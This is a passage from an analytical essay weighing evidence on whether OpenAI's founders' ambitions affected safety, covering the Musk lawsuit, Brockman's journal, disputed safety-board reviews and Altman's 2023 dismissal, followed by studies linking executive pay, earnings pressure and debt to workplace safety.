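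Musk had a reason for wanting control that was not obviously selfish. He feared that Hassabis would use DeepMind to create an AI dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they shared this fear, and that it was therefore foolish to build another company in which one man could become a dictator if he chose.

They were also uneasy about Altman. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," they wrote, adding that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. In the same email they praised him for standing his ground with Musk over long-term control, an issue they had been ready to ignore.

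This is good evidence by the standards set out earlier, because two people who had worked closely with both men wrote it while the decision was still open, and they risked losing both partners by sending it. It is stronger evidence about Musk, because they drew a conclusion about him and gave an example, but only asked questions about Altman. They couldn't work out why Altman wanted the title, which doesn't show that he wanted it for a bad reason. His 2026 answer about impact and leaving a mark would have addressed their question, but it might not have reassured them.

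Sutskever and Brockman made the clearest admission about their own motives. They wrote that "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" had driven their decisions, and that this was why they had not challenged Musk's terms: "We thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" This supports three of the five claims in an accusation of ambition: they had something to gain, they wanted it, and it influenced them. It also comes close to supporting the fourth, since they wrote that they would otherwise have pushed harder on control. But the decision was about who would run the company, not about a test or a release, and they caught the mistake themselves within weeks, before signing anything.

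Musk answered nine minutes later that this was the final straw. He said he would stop paying until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" funding their start-up for free. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

### Brockman's journal

According to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in October that Musk wanted two more board seats, a promise that the pair would not quit for some time, and a signed agreement that they would not recruit colleagues away. Brockman reflected on this in his private journal. Musk's lawyers obtained the journal for the lawsuit and quoted it as proof that the others had secretly planned a for-profit company while Musk went on supporting the nonprofit.

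In the most quoted entry, from 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A B-corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Musk's lawyers read the entry as Brockman worrying about how to conceal his plans. OpenAI replied with longer excerpts and argued that Brockman was explaining why he should refuse Musk's terms, since accepting them and changing course later would be deceptive. OpenAI's reading is more convincing, because a person who intends to lie doesn't usually write that he must avoid a statement in case it turns out to be a lie. In the next lines, Brockman also drafts a more candid message telling Musk that he has concerns and wants to see how much money they can raise.

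In a line that is harder to explain away, Brockman wrote that he could not see how to turn OpenAI into a for-profit without a "very nasty fight", in which Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". The fight was hypothetical, but Brockman evidently thought Musk would be right. The longer excerpts also include the sentence "the true answer is that we want him out", which reflects badly on OpenAI.

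Musk's lawyers also quoted Brockman as saying that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In context, the remark shows a scruple that counts in Brockman's favour at the time, though it doesn't settle whether he lived up to it. Musk left in February 2018, and thirteen months later OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit. OpenAI sent Musk the announcement in advance, and by its account he asked only that it state plainly that he had no financial interest.

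An email that Brockman sent Musk on 31 January 2018 helps to test the accusation. He wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, although the previous November he had written in his journal that he and Sutskever truly wanted the B-corp. This difference does not by itself show deception, because the founders had decided in between to try raising money as a nonprofit. Brockman also told Musk in the email that investors were much keener than donors and that Altman was designing a new way to raise funds. Brockman did not hide where OpenAI was heading, though he kept back his own preference.

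In another journal entry from 2017, Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. OpenAI's reply does not address that line. Together with the admission in "Honest Thoughts", the line leaves little doubt that Brockman wanted to be rich. But many people negotiating for shares in a start-up have made a similar calculation, and the line alone does not show how much money mattered to him compared with everything else.

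His ranking of the options on 6 November is more informative. He put a B-corp with a suitable control structure first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to do "our own thing" third. A nonprofit would have given him no shares, while a company of his own might have made him very rich. If he had wanted the billion above everything, he should have ranked his own company above the nonprofit, though he may have thought that a new company would fail. He also plainly enjoyed competing with Musk. He wrote that if they could raise the money, they would show Musk that they could "outperform him even at something he's great at".

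OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking, but it selected its own excerpts too, and left something out of at least one of them. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, considered the journal when OpenAI asked her to end the case without a trial. She refused, writing that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive", in a part of her order reproduced by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. At that stage a judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably adopt the reading that favours the party who wants a trial, not which of two reasonable readings is right. Her ruling therefore means that Musk's reading is possible, and people who cite it as a finding of fraud are mistaken.

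### What the verdict settled

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk sought damages, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, and Altman's removal from the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. All of this would have helped Musk's own AI company, which is a reason to be careful with his account of events, but it doesn't change what Brockman wrote in 2017.

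On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes that the jury was advisory and that the judge accepted its verdict the same day. OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk occurred before the cut-off dates for the three claims, which The American Bazaar gives as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022.

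According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered questions only about timing and never reached the accusation itself. No court has decided whether Altman and Brockman broke promises to Musk or enriched themselves through a charity, so the verdict neither clears them nor supports Musk. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026) similarly notes that the verdict left open whether OpenAI abandoned its nonprofit mission, a question on which a ruling might have been a landmark.

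Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. To get a decision on the merits, he would first have to persuade its judges that the jury was wrong about the dates.

### Safety in the founders' papers

The public can read Brockman's journal because a lawsuit forced him to hand it over. The public has not seen what Anthropic's founders wrote to each other when they left OpenAI, or when they designed the share that gives them 50.1% of the votes. OpenAI's founders may look greedier and more quarrelsome than Anthropic's partly for this reason. A fair comparison would need both groups' private papers, and those of Anthropic's founders probably contain some embarrassing lines too.

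Even the public papers contain very little evidence of how any of these people would handle a dangerous model. One exception is a November 2015 email in which Altman outlined his plan for OpenAI to Musk. He proposed writing into the bylaws that the company could not release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity without the board's consent. This would have limited his own freedom, which counts in his favour. But it was easy to propose a month before OpenAI's public launch, when the company had nothing to release. Murati's testimony about an internal safety board concerns a much later period, when such limits had real drawbacks.

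The other exception is Brockman's email of January 2018, in which he called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". He wrote that to keep it, OpenAI should put more effort into safety and be unwilling to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". The email should barely change anyone's opinion, because it fits two readings almost equally well. Brockman may have valued safety only as a way to keep the moral high ground. Or he may have cared about safety itself, since he was writing to a wealthy donor who cared about it, and people often give a practical argument for something they also believe in.

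The founders could argue about who would control a superhuman machine, but none of them had to act on these views at the time, because they had no model whose release could hurt anyone. In 2017 OpenAI's proudest achievement was a program that beat top players at the video game Dota, and its robotics team was trying to teach a mechanical hand to solve a Rubik's cube.

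## What do the disputed safety reviews at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023 show?

By 2022 OpenAI had models that could do harm, and a deployment safety board it shared with Microsoft, its largest investor, examined them before release. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 and had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Staff then documented what the model could do, what risks they had measured and how they had reduced them.

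The safety board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which ran the nonprofit that controlled the company. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they relied on him and his staff to tell them what the safety board had decided.

Nobody had a settled method for these reviews. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was an OpenAI director from 2021 to 2023, testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Skipping a review therefore removed a check, but it is hard to say how good that check was.

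### Four incidents

In November 2022, Microsoft was publicly testing an early version of Bing Chat in India, which most of the world would not see until the following February. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that this version already had problems like those that later made the chatbot notorious. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also alleges that Microsoft tested GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, in India without the safety board's approval, and that Altman failed to tell the directors.

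Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson as saying in 2023 that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The statement neither confirms nor rules out a later test with GPT-4. In either case Microsoft ran the test, and we would need to know when Altman learned of it before blaming him for keeping quiet.

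OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner later said that the directors learned of it on Twitter (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). Shivon Zilis, the go-between in the 2017 negotiations, was also a director at the time. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). The two accounts agree if the directors complained after the launch. Both women accused Altman of not telling the board, but neither accused him of making a false statement here. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, so he may not have thought it important enough to mention.

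The third incident does involve a false statement. In the winter of 2022, according to the summary of Hagey's excerpt, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This accusation is unusually easy to check because it concerns whether the safety board approved specific features. But it does not show whether Altman knew he was wrong, or whether OpenAI released the other two enhancements without approval.

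The fourth episode is Altman's incorrect assurance to Mira Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, does not name the model. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, a repost of another trial report, cites The New Yorker in identifying it as GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. The questions in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, also link the episode to GPT-4 Turbo. This episode is separate from the dispute over the GPT-4 enhancements, which happened about a year earlier and concerned what Altman told the directors.

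Murati said she checked with Jason Kwon, the senior lawyer concerned, and confirmed that what he and Altman were saying "were not the same thing." She called this a "misalignment" between the two men, which is milder than her flat "no" on whether Altman had told the truth. She could establish that Kwon disagreed with Altman's version, but not whether Altman had invented it or misunderstood Kwon.

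Accounts also conflict on whether GPT-4 Turbo went without a review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended at the trial that it did. Tokenfeed's *the ceo of the ai safety company allegedly lied about ai safety*, a thin second-hand summary, reports that Murati made sure the safety board reviewed the model anyway. Sutskever, who had described the episode in a memo accusing Altman of lying, admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the review took place, or even whether Altman had been for or against it. A review seems somewhat more likely than not, because a lawyer's contention is not evidence and Murati did check with Kwon. The safety board's records would show whether it happened.

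### The dismissal and the return

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before he acted, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In 2023 he discussed his concerns with three other directors: Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another.

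The memo relies heavily on Murati. Sutskever testified that most or all of its screenshots came from her. She was also his source for the claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior, which she had heard from another executive and he never checked. He didn't speak to Kwon about the lawyers' advice either. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". On GPT-4 Turbo, the memo and Murati's testimony therefore count as one source, although the screenshots may have contained Altman's own words.

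The directors also had their own grounds. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, and that he resisted oversight. They had also been surprised to learn that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up investment fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. By her account, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board, when they were already discussing whether to dismiss him.

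On 16 November 2023 Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. At one meeting Murati and other executives told the directors to explain themselves or resign within 30 minutes, or the executive team would quit.

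More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Murati's name came first. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that she and Altman exchanged over 14 hours while discussing whether he could return. Murati had given Sutskever much of his material, but Toner testified that she seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her staff so. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position would influence the outcome.

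Murati's explanation is that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She wanted Altman to stay, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. This is consistent with her complaints, since she could believe that Altman misled people and still think that losing him in this way would be worse. Sutskever gave a similar reason for signing the letter. He also said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

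The revolt is poor evidence that Altman had been honest, because the employees didn't know what the directors knew, and many held shares that would lose value if the company collapsed. It does show that the directors' formal power gave them little control once the staff and Microsoft had sided with Altman. The remaining directors met with Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but Altman was back within days. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chairman, the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

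### "Not about safety"

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but has never published a full report. The lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. They concluded that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board, and that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The new board then declared its full confidence in him.

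Toner had said much the same three months earlier. Fortune reported in December 2023 that she told The Wall Street Journal the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. She also wrote that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI down. This remark is stronger evidence on this point than the summary, because citing danger as the reason would have made her decision look better to many people.

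Altman's defenders can fairly cite both statements against the story that the directors had discovered a dangerous model and Altman wanted to release it anyway. But the statements don't show that he had been truthful about safety reviews. If directors can't trust what a chief executive tells them about approvals, that is partly a safety problem. Field lists OpenAI's safety processes among the subjects on which Altman allegedly lied or left things out. The published summary of WilmerHale's review addresses why the directors acted, which doesn't change the evidence from the safety board's records. WilmerHale also worked for a board that had reason to want the matter closed.

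At the trial in May 2026, Altman disputed earlier witnesses' testimony about his honesty and called himself "honest and trustworthy" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). We would expect a general denial like this whether or not he was honest. A specific account of his conversation with Kwon would be much stronger evidence. The jury decided the case on timing, so it made no finding about any of the four incidents.

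### What the witnesses had at stake

Almost every witness had something to gain. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in a fight with Altman. OpenAI's lawyer also pointed out that Toner had a personal link to Anthropic through her work with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's Daniela Amodei. That link is a reason to examine her judgment of the two companies carefully, but it is irrelevant to how many enhancements the safety board approved.

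Sutskever had founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, but he still held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion. Testimony that helped Musk remove Altman could have cost him a lot of money, so his criticism of Altman is more credible than a rival's would normally be. His admissions about the memo are even more credible because they embarrassed him.

Murati also runs a competitor now, but she put her complaints in writing long before that. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman himself, she described constant panic, shifting priorities and decisions made behind her back. A wish to damage a future rival cannot explain a document written that early. She testified that her complaints were "completely management related", and she did not present them as a warning about safety. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan,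 2025) cites a report by Karen Hao that Murati told staff in 2023 she was not comfortable with Altman "leading us to AGI". Either her worries went beyond management, or she thought bad management was reason enough not to trust someone with AGI.

Other witnesses may have kept quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticized the company. Altman said he had not known about this and was embarrassed by it. Whoever was responsible, the lack of public complaints from former staff before that date is weak evidence that they had none.

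### Testing the accusation against each incident

The first two steps of the accusation are much the same for all four incidents. Altman stood to gain from fast releases even without shares, because successful products brought him fame and influence. In 2026 he said that power came closer than money to explaining why he does the job, which suggests that he wanted that fame and influence. The other three steps depend on what happened in each incident.

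| Incident | Did the wish influence what Altman did? | Would the decision have been different without it? | Was the outcome less safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in India, 2022 | No evidence, since Microsoft ran the test | Probably not | Possibly: the chatbot misbehaved |
| ChatGPT launch, November 2022 | Possibly, if he wanted to keep the directors out | Unknown: they might have agreed to it | Unknown |
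| GPT-4 enhancements, winter 2022 | Possibly, if he knew the statement was false | Unknown: the other two may not have gone out | Unknown |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Possibly, if he invented the lawyers' advice | Probably not, if Murati sent the model for review | Probably not, on the same condition |

The evidence of a bad result is strongest for the Indian test, though this case also has the weakest evidence against Altman. It is uncertain whether a review would have helped even in this case. Microsoft wrote that its experts had tested Bing Chat in many rounds before the limited release of February 2023, but it still misbehaved so badly that the company had to cap the length of conversations.

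Altman probably made a false statement about the enhancements and another about GPT-4 Turbo. The evidence is reasonably good, though each accusation rests mainly on one person's account. It is much less certain that a review didn't happen because of something he said. His statement about GPT-4 Turbo may have had no effect only because Murati checked it, so she deserves the credit for that rather than Altman.

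Whether Altman wanted power is a separate question, because haste would have led him to make many of the same statements. Murati's 2022 document describes a company whose top goal was $100 million in revenue, and records Altman's position as "it didn't matter how we got to this number". A chief executive who thought that way might tell people that approvals were complete because he assumed they soon would be. Competition can also explain the hurry, but it doesn't explain the falsehoods well, because a leader under pressure from rivals could openly ask for a faster review.

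Altman may also have said whatever would end an awkward conversation. Murati's main complaint was that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". If he told the directors that the safety board was satisfied and told Murati that the lawyers were satisfied, that would fit this habit well. This explanation fits less well with her and Sutskever's claim that he pitted executives against one another, although contradictory assurances can set people at odds without anyone planning it.

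The evidence for a wish for power comes mostly from outside the safety reviews. Messaging the directors about ChatGPT would have taken minutes, so haste is a weak excuse for not doing it, unless Altman didn't think of it. Misleading directors to remove a critic would not have sped up any release. If a leader who wants control is three times as likely to do this as one who is merely in a hurry, a confirmed case would raise the probability that the leader wants control from 50% to 75%.

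But this case is not confirmed. The account of the lies is Toner's own, and someone could want her off the board without seeking power. Sutskever thought that her publishing the article as a director was "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed it with Altman and at one point supported removing her, shortly before he voted with her to remove Altman.

Toner and McCauley themselves put much of the blame on incentives. In a 2024 article for The Economist, they wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". That pressure would apply to any chief executive of the company.

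The directors did not need to determine Altman's motives before acting. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board cannot accept a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely tells others that none was required, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's side paid Schizer between $300,000 and $375,000, by his own estimate, and his testimony assumed facts that Musk's lawyers had yet to prove. Still, his reasoning holds whether the falsehood came from ambition, hurry or a dislike of arguments, because in each case the directors lose their ability to supervise.

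Sutskever had thought dismissal was the right response, but he no longer expected much from a change of leader. He said in his 2025 deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing among the candidates will be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for anyone who could be described as a saint to get the job.

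## Do executives' incentives and personalities affect safety in other industries?

There are too few AI companies for researchers to work out how a leader's pay or character affects safety on average. Makers of food, medical devices and machinery provide thousands of cases, because American agencies have counted recalls and workplace injuries for decades. Researchers have compared those counts with company debt, chief executives' shareholdings and, with less success, chief executives' personalities.

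### Options and shares

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose one chief executive holds options to buy a million shares at $100, and another owns a million shares worth $100 each. If the price rises to $150, both gain $50 million. If it falls to $50, the owner loses $50 million, while the option holder doesn't use the options and loses nothing. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the option holder gains $25 million on average and the owner breaks even. Boards grant options partly because they think chief executives are otherwise too cautious.

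Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, asked whether options also make executives less cautious about product safety. They followed 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2004 and 2011. The companies made food, drinks and medical devices, according to a summary by the NC State ERM Initiative. The researchers measured the share of each executive's pay over two years that came as options, then checked whether the company had a serious recall the following year. Recalls were more likely when options made up a larger share of pay, especially if the chief executive was new to the job.

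Founders were the exception. In a university article by Gilroy (2015), Adam Wowak called them "more or less immune" to the effect of options and suggested that they care more about protecting their company than about a large payout. This is mildly reassuring about AI founders, but the result is only about how founders respond to options, so their products may not be safer. A founder who already owns many shares may barely notice an extra grant of options.

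A larger study, *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2025), examined workplace violations, from unsafe machinery to unpaid wages, at 1,916 American companies from 2000 to 2018. The researchers calculated how much each chief executive's wealth would grow if the share price became more volatile, a direct measure of the reward for taking risks. A one-standard-deviation increase in this reward was associated with 6.7% more violations. The average company had about 0.4 violations a year, so the difference amounts to about one extra violation per company every 37 years.

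They also used a natural experiment. From 2005, an accounting rule made companies count stock options as an expense, and many then granted fewer. Violations also fell, and it is hard to see how the rule could have made workplaces safer except by changing pay. But researchers who used the same rule to study other kinds of corporate risk got mixed results.

Executives who own shares lose money when the price falls, so Wowak thought shares might encourage better judgment than options do. But Mukherjee and three colleagues found that companies were slower to recall products when their chief executives owned larger stakes. In *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties*, they analyzed 2,144 recalls by 50 medical device companies from 2002 to 2015. A stake 2 percentage points larger was associated with a delay of 26 days between discovering a defect and starting the recall,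 and the delays were longer for more dangerous defects.

Greed alone is a poor explanation for the recall delays, since they cost the owners money. Waiting three more weeks nearly doubled the fall in the share price, on average, according to Gies College of Business' *CEO stock ownership affects medical device recall timing* (2023). An executive with a lot to lose may hope that the defect will turn out to be minor, a sincere mistake of the kind that conflict-of-interest rules are meant to catch. Another possible explanation is that executives with large stakes tend to run smaller companies, which have fewer engineers to investigate a complaint. The researchers ran several checks for such alternatives, and the result held.

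The delays also complicate the findings about options. A recall can mean that a product was badly made, but also that the company was quick to admit the defect. Founders with few recalls may make safer products, or they may be slower to admit defects. An AI company's published incidents are ambiguous in the same way, because the company with the longest list may just be the one that looks hardest for problems.

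### Deadlines and shortages of money

Listed companies report their profits every quarter, and investors punish those that fall short of analysts' forecasts. When eBay missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, its share price fell 22%. A company that only just meets the forecast has often had to strain to do so, unlike one that beats it comfortably.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used this difference to identify companies under pressure. They compared injuries using 2002 to 2011 records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured each year at companies that met or just beat their forecasts, compared with about one in 27 at other companies. The injury rate was therefore roughly 12% higher at the companies under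 pressure.

The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with cuts to the category of spending that includes training and supervision. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), a summary of their own study, Caskey and Ozel add that the link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where an injury costs the employer more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Pressure to hit a target seems to do less harm when someone outside management can penalize the company for injuries.

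Companies that exactly meet their forecasts may differ from others in ways unrelated to deadlines. For example, their managers may push every part of the business close to its limits. The study also doesn't show that anyone chose profit over safety. Caskey and Ozel think managers and workers may overlook a remote danger when a deadline is near.

A shortage of money can have a similar effect. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009. They compared each workplace with itself over time, so permanent differences between workplaces, such as a foundry and an office, did not affect the results. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, injuries rose by 5.6% the next year. That is roughly one more injury at the average workplace in the sample, which had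 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year.

Debt is not random, though. Bad managers may both borrow too much and neglect safety, and Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating this result as strong evidence of cause and effect. They therefore looked for events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to injuries, and found three:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave a windfall to those with such profits.
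- When credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, companies with a lot of debt about to fall due were suddenly short of money.
- Oil prices rose from about $25 to over $130 a barrel between 2002 and 2008, which enriched oil producers that also owned other businesses. The researchers counted injuries only in the other businesses.

In each case, they matched affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. On average, the estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers a company's injury rate by 8.4 to 11.9%. The oil test is the weakest of the three, since it covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. But any other explanation would have to account for the same pattern in three unrelated events, which makes this the best evidence of causation among these studies. The effect has nothing to do with executives' character, because a tax holiday or a credit freeze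 does not change who runs a company.

Spending on safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and because serious accidents are rare enough that managers struggle to prove to investors that the money was well spent. Cohn and Wardlaw give the example of BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. Investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety gets worse after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors gain influence over it.

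Investors are not always bad for safety. Liang, Qi and colleagues found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones, and linked the difference to closer attention from the media and regulators. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts also have fewer injuries, and that their managers talk more about safety when they present results. A stock market listing therefore brings both pressure to hit targets, which seems to harm safety, and outside scrutiny, which seems to improve it, as Anthropic has found since November 2026. However, outsiders can only respond to what they can see, and while OSHA requires employers to log injuries in a standard form, AI companies still choose much of what they disclose about their safety tests.

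### Founders and powerful chief executives

Two studies seem to disagree about founders. Wowak and his colleagues found that stock options did not influence them, but *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce* (Haga, Huhtamäki and Sundvik, 2021) found more injuries at companies that founders ran. The second study used 31,924 yearly workplace records from 2002 to 2011 and distinguished several kinds of power that chief executives can have. Those who also chaired the board had structural power, and those who had founded the company had ownership power.

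Both findings can be true, because a founder may ignore stock options and still run a dangerous factory. Founder-led companies are often young and growing fast, and Cohn and Wardlaw point out that fast growth can temporarily raise injury rates because new employees are inexperienced and everyone is overworked. This explanation would also apply to an AI company that doubles its staff in a year, whatever its founder's motives.

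Companies whose chief executives also chaired the board had safer workplaces. *Powerful CEOs seem to be better positioned to foster safe workplaces* (Safety+Health, 2021) puts the difference at 1.75 injuries a year per 100 full-time employees. This is suspiciously large, since the ordinary companies Caskey and Ozel studied had fewer than four injuries per 100 workers in total. Chairing the board is unlikely to prevent almost half of all injuries, so the two groups of companies probably differed in other ways.

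Many founders now keep control through shares with extra votes. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found that about 35% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had unequal voting rights, up from about 10% in 2000. Founder-led technology companies account for most of the recent increase. Adams and Ferreira consider the evidence inconclusive on whether such structures raise or lower a company's value.

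There is less evidence on how these structures affect other people. *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility* (Forst, Chavez and colleagues, 2021) compared insiders' votes with their economic stakes. The more the votes exceeded the stakes, the worse the company tended to score on its treatment of employees and communities. Anthropic's founders control most shareholder votes but own only about 10% of the company, so the gap there is wide. But the relationship was weaker at companies with plenty of money. Social responsibility scores are also less objective than injury counts, and are weak evidence of how carefully a company tests a dangerous product.

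Power may mainly let leaders act more freely on the character they already have. Claims Journal (2026) describes research in which companies had about 24% fewer injuries if their chief executives grew up amid disasters. The difference was largest where the chief executive was powerful compared with the board, pressure to meet earnings targets was intense, and unions were weak. If the result is right, a strong board matters more under a leader who doesn't care about safety than under one who does, but a board can't be sure in advance which kind it has.

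O'Sullivan, Zolotoy and colleagues (2024), in *Are employees safer when the CEO looks greedy?*, found that workplaces are safer under chief executives who look greedy. They think such leaders expect the public to judge them harshly after an accident, and so take more care to avoid one. The link was weaker for leaders insulated from public opinion. An AI founder widely suspected of wanting power might be careful for the same reason, as long as a scandal could still harm the founder.

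These results deserve some suspicion, because researchers can test many traits of chief executives against the same kind of injury records. If 20 traits had no effect and each had the usual 5% chance of passing a significance test, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The studies of deadlines and cash are more convincing because they also trace how the pressure leads to injuries.

Chief executives also work far from the machines. A Canadian team surveyed 2,714 frontline workers, 1,398 supervisors and 229 senior managers in 54 organizations. According to OHS Insider's *Study Shows CEOs Indirectly Influence Safety Culture & Worker Injuries*, the team found that chief executives affect injuries mostly through the people below them. AI founders may have a more direct effect, since they can often set release dates themselves.

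### Scoring speeches for a wish for power

The psychologist David Winter developed a method for measuring motives from a distance. A trained coder reads a speech and marks every image of power, achievement or affiliation. Power images show someone trying to control, influence, impress or forcefully affect others. Achievement images concern doing something well or first, and affiliation images concern warm relations between people. "We will make our rivals accept our rules" would count as power, and "we built the most accurate model" as achievement.

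The coder then divides the number of images by the length of the text. A 6,000-word speech with 24 power images has 4 per 1,000 words. To compare speakers, Winter converts the rates to a scale on which the group's average is 50 and one standard deviation is 10. If the group averages 5 images per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 2, a speaker with 4 scores 45.

To check that two coders reach nearly the same result, Winter doubles the number of images that both marked and divides by the total number of marks. If one coder marks 20 images, the other marks 22, and 18 are the same, the agreement is 36/42, or 0.86. Coders normally train until their agreement with an expert's scoring is at least 0.85. High agreement shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but not that the images reveal what the speaker wants.

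Winter (1987), in *Leader Appeal, Leader Performance, and the Motive Profiles of Leaders and Followers*, scored the first inaugural addresses of American presidents for power imagery. Presidents who used more of it were more likely to lead the country into war, and historians tended to rate them as greater presidents. The second finding is a reason to hesitate before treating a wish for power as a defect. However, both findings rest on fewer than 40 people, and they may not be independent, because historians may rate presidents highly for having fought wars.

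Presidents have speechwriters, but Winter argues that leaders choose writers who can express their outlook, and that they approve the text before delivering it. This is plausible for a president's inaugural address but less so for a company's announcement, which lawyers and publicists may have rewritten several times. Circumstances also affect what leaders say. A president who takes office as war approaches will talk about force even if he hates it, so the coming war may cause the imagery instead of the other way around.

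AI leaders pose a further problem because they often discuss power itself. An executive who writes about which governments should control superintelligence will use a lot of power imagery, even when arguing that nobody should have too much power. Coders could reduce the problem by using unscripted interviews and by comparing leaders only when they discuss the same topic, such as a delayed product. Even then, a high score would show only that the speaker thinks about power a lot.

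### Photographs, pronouns and pay

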